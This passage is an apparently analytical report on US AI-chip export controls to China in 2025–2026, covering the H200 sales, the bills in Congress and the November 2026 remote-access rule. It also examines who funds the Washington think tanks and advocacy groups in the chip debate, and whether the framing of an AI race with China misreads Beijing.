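Few of the chips arrived, because Beijing held them back. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 each and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia said that month that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping them, but gave no reason. At about $30,000 a chip, the price that IAPS's estimates imply, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 reportedly in Hong Kong.

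### Feith, Khan and the bills in Congress

Some of the administration's critics had recently worked on the policy themselves. David Feith was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, the post Tarun Chhabra had held under Biden. In April 2025 the White House dismissed Feith and several colleagues after the activist Laura Loomer questioned their loyalty to Trump. The government blocked the H20 that same month, so his removal did not immediately soften its policy. Feith is now a senior fellow at Hudson.

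Saif Khan, who wrote CSET's chokepoint papers, went from the NSC to the Commerce Department, where he was the secretary's main adviser on AI. He has also advised the House's China committee. He is now at the Institute for Progress, where his staff profile, *Saif Khan*, lists the H200 paper among his work.

Feith (2026) told senators in June that the administration had let the controls weaken. Commerce was on course to add fewer names to the Entity List than in any year of the past decade. In 2025 it had extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a listed one, then shelved that rule when Beijing threatened retaliation. Japanese and Dutch suppliers were still selling China chipmaking equipment, and American firms were selling it from plants abroad.

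Feith wanted Congress to write stricter controls into law. He backed six bills, including these four:

- The **AI Overwatch Act** would limit exports of the most capable chips and make Commerce notify Congress before it approved sensitive licences.
- The **MATCH Act** would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American equipment controls, and would reach their companies' products through American law if they refused.
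- The **Remote Access Security Act** would extend export controls to chips that customers rent over the internet.
- The **Chip Security Act** would require chipmakers to build in ways of detecting diversion. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

FDD Action's letter backing AI export bills came the same month, while the Senate Banking Committee was considering whether to take up the package. On 12 November a group of senators was still asking Commerce to address remote access and smuggling.

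### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Commerce did act on remote access that month, amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Investigators suspect it of selling Chinese companies remote access to those chips, according to McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after finding signs of diversion. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the case. In November 2026, House Democrats demanded records on whether officials had halted the inquiry. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

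BIS announced the new rule on 15 November, issued it the next day and put it into force on the 19th. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that could give substantial computing capacity to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule limits such use at any one site to 12 million units of processing performance, roughly what 750 H200s provide, unless BIS approves more. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion.

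Washington had known about this gap for years. Biden's officials restricted remote access in their last days in office, but Trump's officials removed the restriction without replacing it. Feith had asked for a new one in June, though the scandal probably explains the timing better than his advice does. While officials were finishing the rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Unusually, the Treasury and the NSC wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury had led the opposition to chip controls in 2022.

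| Subject | Advice | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales | Institute for Progress: block them | Blocked them in April 2025, allowed them again in July |
| H200 sales | Institute for Progress and CNAS: keep them banned | Allowed them in December 2025 and approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026 |
| Subsidiaries of listed firms | Feith: restrict them automatically | Adopted a rule in 2025, then shelved it |
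| Remote access | Feith: restrict it | Restricted it in November 2026 |
| Chip tracking | CNAS and Institute for Progress: encourage it | Senate bill introduced in May 2025, in committee in June 2026 |

### Have the controls worked?

Critics say controls cost American firms sales and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to improve. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding China was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). ITIF argues that Beijing's own ban on Nvidia purchases shows the American ban on the H20 had been giving China what it wanted. Charles Wessner of CSIS, who disagrees with his colleague Greg Allen about the controls, raised the same objections to them in September 2026.

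Feith replies, much as Allen does about solar cells, that China came to dominate high-speed rail, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, so it would pursue self-reliance in chips anyway. The Institute for Progress adds that Chinese factories cannot meet demand and that Beijing steers some buyers towards domestic chips. Huawei can therefore sell everything it makes, and each American chip adds to China's total.

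This is nearly the opposite of Khan and Flynn's warning in 2020 that chip bans would help pay for Chinese factories to improve. The two positions are compatible if equipment controls, which Khan and Flynn wanted first, now stop those factories from growing quickly. But Feith himself says those controls are loose, which weakens the argument that the positions are compatible.

The H200 approvals tested both sides' predictions. Selling the chip did little to win back the Chinese market, because Beijing chose to protect its own suppliers. That counts against the claim that sales keep China dependent on American technology. But the Institute for Progress was also wrong to expect Chinese companies to buy H200s in large numbers if Washington let them. The debate in China suggests that Beijing's choice had a serious downside. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory,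 reports that those who wanted to buy the chips argued that China's AI would otherwise fall well behind America's.

Estimates of Chinese output are still low. The figure Feith cited for Huawei, 1 to 2 percent of American output in 2026, is a forecast by opponents of sales, published in an October 2025 Institute for Progress paper. CNAS, using outside estimates, reached a total within the institute's range, but warned that production could be much higher if China overcomes its shortage of advanced memory. Chinese industry is making progress, though, and one forecast had SMIC producing 2.75 times as many AI processors for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the start. By August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market.

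The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. The senators who wrote to Commerce in November cited estimates that China was six to nine months behind. Supporters of controls say this is largely because Chinese companies still got advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its best-known models largely on Nvidia chips that it had bought legally before Washington restricted them, and other companies smuggled chips or rented them abroad. The supporters may be right, and China might be further behind under stricter rules. But if every Chinese success counts as a sign of poor enforcement, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the controls themselves do not work.

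## Who pays for the China argument, and what do its critics say?

Nvidia funds CNAS and CSIS, although authors at both want to stop it from selling its best chips to China. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about dangerous AI, also gives to CNAS and is CSET's main funder. Critics tend to focus on one group of donors. Some point to the arms makers and Taiwan, which benefit when Washington fears China, while David Sacks and his allies point to the donors concerned with AI safety.

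### What the institutes disclose

CSET depends most on a single donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving and funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave Georgetown University $55 million in January 2019 to start the center. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of $101.9 million. CSET also lists the Hewlett Foundation, a university network and Georgetown itself as supporters.

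The Institute for Progress takes no money from companies or foreign governments. Its *Team* page lists the Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation as funders and says that most of their money is not tied to a project. Open Philanthropy gave $2.2 million in October 2021, before the institute launched (Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*), and later added $9.3 million over three years. Both grants came from its programme on innovation policy. Open Philanthropy says its $5.1 million for AI work at CNAS came instead from its programme on AI risk.

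CNAS, CSIS and Hudson draw on many more donors. CNAS publishes a list of donors by size of gift, as does Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report*. CSIS has separate lists for *Corporations* and *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government*, which according to its *Our Donors* cover the year to September 2025.

| Donors | CNAS, year to September 2024 | CSIS, year to September 2025 | Hudson, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
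| Defence companies | Northrop Grumman ($500,000 or more); Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing ($100,000 to $249,999) | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics, RTX ($250,000 or more) | Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Boeing ($50,000 or more) |
| Technology companies | Amazon, Microsoft ($500,000 or more); Nvidia, Meta, Qualcomm ($100,000 to $249,999) | Amazon, Qualcomm ($250,000 or more); ASML, Google, Microsoft ($100,000 to $249,999); Nvidia, Meta ($50,000 to $99,999) | Meta, Qualcomm ($50,000 or more) |
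| Foreign governments and their offices | Japan, Taiwan ($100,000 to $249,999) | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan ($250,000 or more); Qatar, United Arab Emirates ($100,000 to $249,999) | Taiwan ($50,000 or more) |

Hudson relies less on companies than the table suggests. In 2024 it got 15 percent of its $32.9 million in revenue from companies and 44 percent from its own investments. CSIS's largest foundation donors range from the Open Society Foundations on the left to the Sarah Scaife Foundation on the right, according to its *Foundation and Nonprofit*. CNAS's donors also include CSET, which gave between $100,000 and $249,999.

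FDD's funding is the hardest to assess. FDD says it accepts no money from foreign governments. It invites gifts of $10,000 or more, but its appeals do not name donors. Militarist Monitor's *Foundation for Defense of Democracies*, a critical profile, lists Home Depot co-founder Bernard Marcus as a board member in 2017, but that is little evidence of who pays for FDD's work on AI.

### The American Edge Project

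The American Edge Project's first tax filing starts on 10 December 2019, and by the following October the group had received one donation, of $4 million. Facebook had told the Washington Post in May 2020 that it was contributing, so Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* concluded that Facebook was then the only funder. Meta donated $38 million over the group's first two fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Another $47.5 million came in the 2021–22 fiscal year from a source that American Edge, as a 501(c)(4) organisation, does not have to name.

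American Edge, which Facebook funded, ran its first advertisement in August 2020, with the mild message that technology was keeping Americans connected. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills, and American Edge published a list of five ways the bills would let China win. A television advertisement that August showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked who would lead the future. In its own advertisements that year, Facebook welcomed new rules on privacy and election interference but did not mention antitrust. Facebook could look cooperative while American Edge fought the bills that threatened the company most.

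By December 2021 the Tech Transparency Project had counted more than $5.4 million in advertising by American Edge. About $935,000 of that went to sponsoring newsletters that congressional staff read, such as Politico's and Axios's. The group also commissioned five opinion polls from Ipsos, and its advisers cited them in newspaper articles.

The group funded some of its apparent allies. In 2020 it gave eight of its 24 member organisations between $7,500 and $25,000 each, with the largest grant going to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank. That October Lexington published a 21-page paper in which it warned that America would lose its position as the leading power if its technology sector faltered. It disclosed the funding on the last page. At least four other members took money directly from Facebook, so at least half the members had financial ties to the company.

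American Edge turned to AI in 2024. Between February and June it spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, which at least six million people saw. One called such regulation "pro-China legislation". The advertisements asked people to write to their representatives but did not say which bills to oppose. In May 2025 the group announced a seven-figure campaign on television and social media. Its advertisement warned that the country dominating "both open- and closed-source artificial intelligence" would define the future, according to Axios. The mention of open-source AI suited Meta, which released its Llama models openly.

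Doug Kelly, the group's chief executive, says that China has a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader and that Americans need to know about it. He may well believe this, but American Edge has used the same warning to argue against first antitrust law and then AI regulation, both of which threatened Meta. Transformer reported that in 2026 Kelly also said Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres.

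### Do donors shape the institutes' conclusions?

None of the research institutes has such a close tie to one company's interests, but critics accuse them of a subtler version of the same thing. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, says CNAS has repeatedly broken its own ethics policy. An encyclopedia entry, *Center for a New American Security*, notes that in 2020 CNAS advised Washington to strengthen its diplomatic and security ties with Taiwan, after Taiwan had given CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999. This is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that the money changed the advice, since Taiwan has good reason to give to people who already support it.

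The chip companies provide a better test of whether donors can buy favourable conclusions, because researchers at the institutes they fund often recommend the opposite of what they want. CNAS takes money from Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, and its researchers argued against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. ASML gives to CSIS, where Greg Allen wants tight controls on the machines ASML makes. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, gives to Hudson, where David Feith wants Congress to press Japan into matching American restrictions.

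A sceptic could reply that CNAS sided with the larger donor. Open Philanthropy gave it at least $500,000 in the year when Nvidia gave less than half that. Sacks makes a similar charge, complaining of "propaganda money" from effective altruism, according to Fortune (2025). Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good with their donations, and some of them prioritize preventing catastrophes such as rogue AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher cited by Fortune, counts more than $1 billion from a few such donors and names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. Open Philanthropy disputed the criticism.

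Weiss-Blatt's total covers hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a halt to development, so it is a poor measure of the money behind chip controls. Sacks brought chips into the argument in November 2026, after Nvidia's board forced out Jensen Huang. He presented Huang's removal as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls by the research firm Rhodium Group.

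The claim that safety-minded donors helped build the expertise behind the controls has a good deal of truth in it. Politico, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at CSET, CNAS, RAND and other think tanks. Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon fellowship, which placed AI specialists in federal departments, congressional offices and think tanks. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

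But people reached the same conclusions without this money. Open Philanthropy does not appear among Hudson's 2024 donors, and Hudson's Feith and Michael Sobolik want controls at least as strict as those CNAS's authors recommend. Sacks also has interests of his own. Transformer reports that he is an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI. The Revolving Door Project calls him a key voice in the White House's efforts to loosen restrictions on chip sales abroad, including a May 2025 deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 AI chips.

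The institutes reply that donors have no say over their findings. CNAS says it makes each donor agree in writing that the center keeps full control of its work, and that it refuses money from mainly political 501(c)(4) groups. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, said long-term funding let his researchers choose their own subjects. These rules guard against a donor who asks for a particular conclusion, but not against one who chooses to fund people whose views it likes.

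Open Philanthropy chose Jason Matheny as CSET's first director. It wrote in 2019 that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if he left, but it made its second-largest grant to CSET in the months after he went to the White House. Helen Toner had worked for the foundation before she helped set up CSET. Even if it never reads a draft, a funder that selects the founders and pays for a staff of 50 has a great deal of influence over which questions Washington hears about.

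The think tanks also influenced their funders. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, thinks CSET exists only because Matheny persuaded funders to care about China's progress in AI, which they had ignored. This is only his theory, but it fits what Open Philanthropy wrote about the founding grant. The foundation complained that security officials were "often overly focused on technological superiority" and warned that pursuing it single-mindedly could make arms races and accidents more likely. It took this argument from a CNAS paper by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary.

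Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the criticism of the China race. It is the main funder of Transformer, and it supports the Tarbell Center, which places journalists at news outlets. One of Tarbell's journalists wrote Transformer's critical history of the race framing, and Tarbell also pays for a fellow at ChinaTalk. Transformer discloses its connection to Coefficient Giving. That connection is a reason to discount its reporting on its funder's opponents a little, including American Edge, although Meta's advertising data and tax records support the main figures there. Coefficient Giving therefore funds both researchers who want to deny China chips and journalists who think the race is largely a myth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it pays for a single position on China.

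### Is CSET hawkish?

People who worry about AI safety disagree about how hawkish CSET is. Some see it as generally opposed to escalation with China and treat its export-control work as an awkward exception. Others consider export controls a central example of hawkishness, since many of their supporters wanted above all to beat China in AI. A middle position is that restricting chips slows China down without directly speeding up American AI, so a person could support the controls while opposing a faster race at home. This may explain why the controls appealed to some people who feared an arms race.

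Toner has written repeatedly against the race framing and hawkishness towards China, but she is also sceptical of easy alternatives. In her ChinaTalk interview, she said the two countries had no dialogue on avoiding a race to superintelligence because they did not agree on what the problem was. At one meeting she attended, even the Chinese organisers disagreed about whether to discuss only superintelligence.

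The label fits some of CSET's work and former staff better than it fits the institute as a whole. Saif Khan's plan to keep China dependent on foreign chips was plainly an attempt to hold back a rival. But a reader could accept much of CSET's other work, such as its data on what the Chinese army buys, without supporting that policy.

### Does the race framing misread China?

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, among others, thinks Washington has misunderstood what Beijing wants. In his view, the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on getting AI into industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one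 place, which a state project to build AGI would need.

Kyle Chan said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI in factories, hospitals, drug research and government offices. R. David Edelman, a former Obama official, said on the same programme that the race was mostly an after-the-fact justification for American policy, though he thought the idea had deeper roots in China's own politics. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

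These critics think the mistake does damage. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House declared a race for "global dominance" at the start of its new AI plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it much harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the race framing crowds out more useful policy and contact between the two countries.

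The evidence about Beijing's plans is fairly strong, but China's preference for wide adoption may be partly a result of the export controls. Ng herself says that staking everything on ever larger models would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Sheehan would answer that the party saw AI in much the same way six years ago, before the 2022 rule. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and they might try harder if they could buy the chips.

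Supporters of controls say that China's capabilities matter whatever Beijing intends. Jake Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI will bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never give up to China. A government can change its plans far faster than it can build chip factories, so supporters think it is safer to judge China by what it could do. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many of the hawks also think that AI that helps to build its successors could soon give whoever is ahead a decisive lead. They add that if such systems are dangerous enough to justify slowing development, America can safely do so only if China does too.

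That last argument explains the alliance between people who fear AI and people who fear China, which Sacks finds suspicious. The argument still depends on the lead being decisive. If the benefits of AI come gradually through use, as Chan and Edelman expect, chips would still matter, because running AI in every factory and office takes computing power. But the case for denying China chips would then rest on slowing its whole economy, which is harder to defend in public.

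Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks this is already the real policy and that the military rationale for the controls hides an economic one. Biden's instructions on economic competition with China give this view some support, because they went well beyond the military uses that officially justified the 2022 rule. But the allies did take the military argument seriously. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan adopted its controls mainly to keep China from developing AI for military use, and tolerated the lost sales because it could not accept a conflict with Washington.
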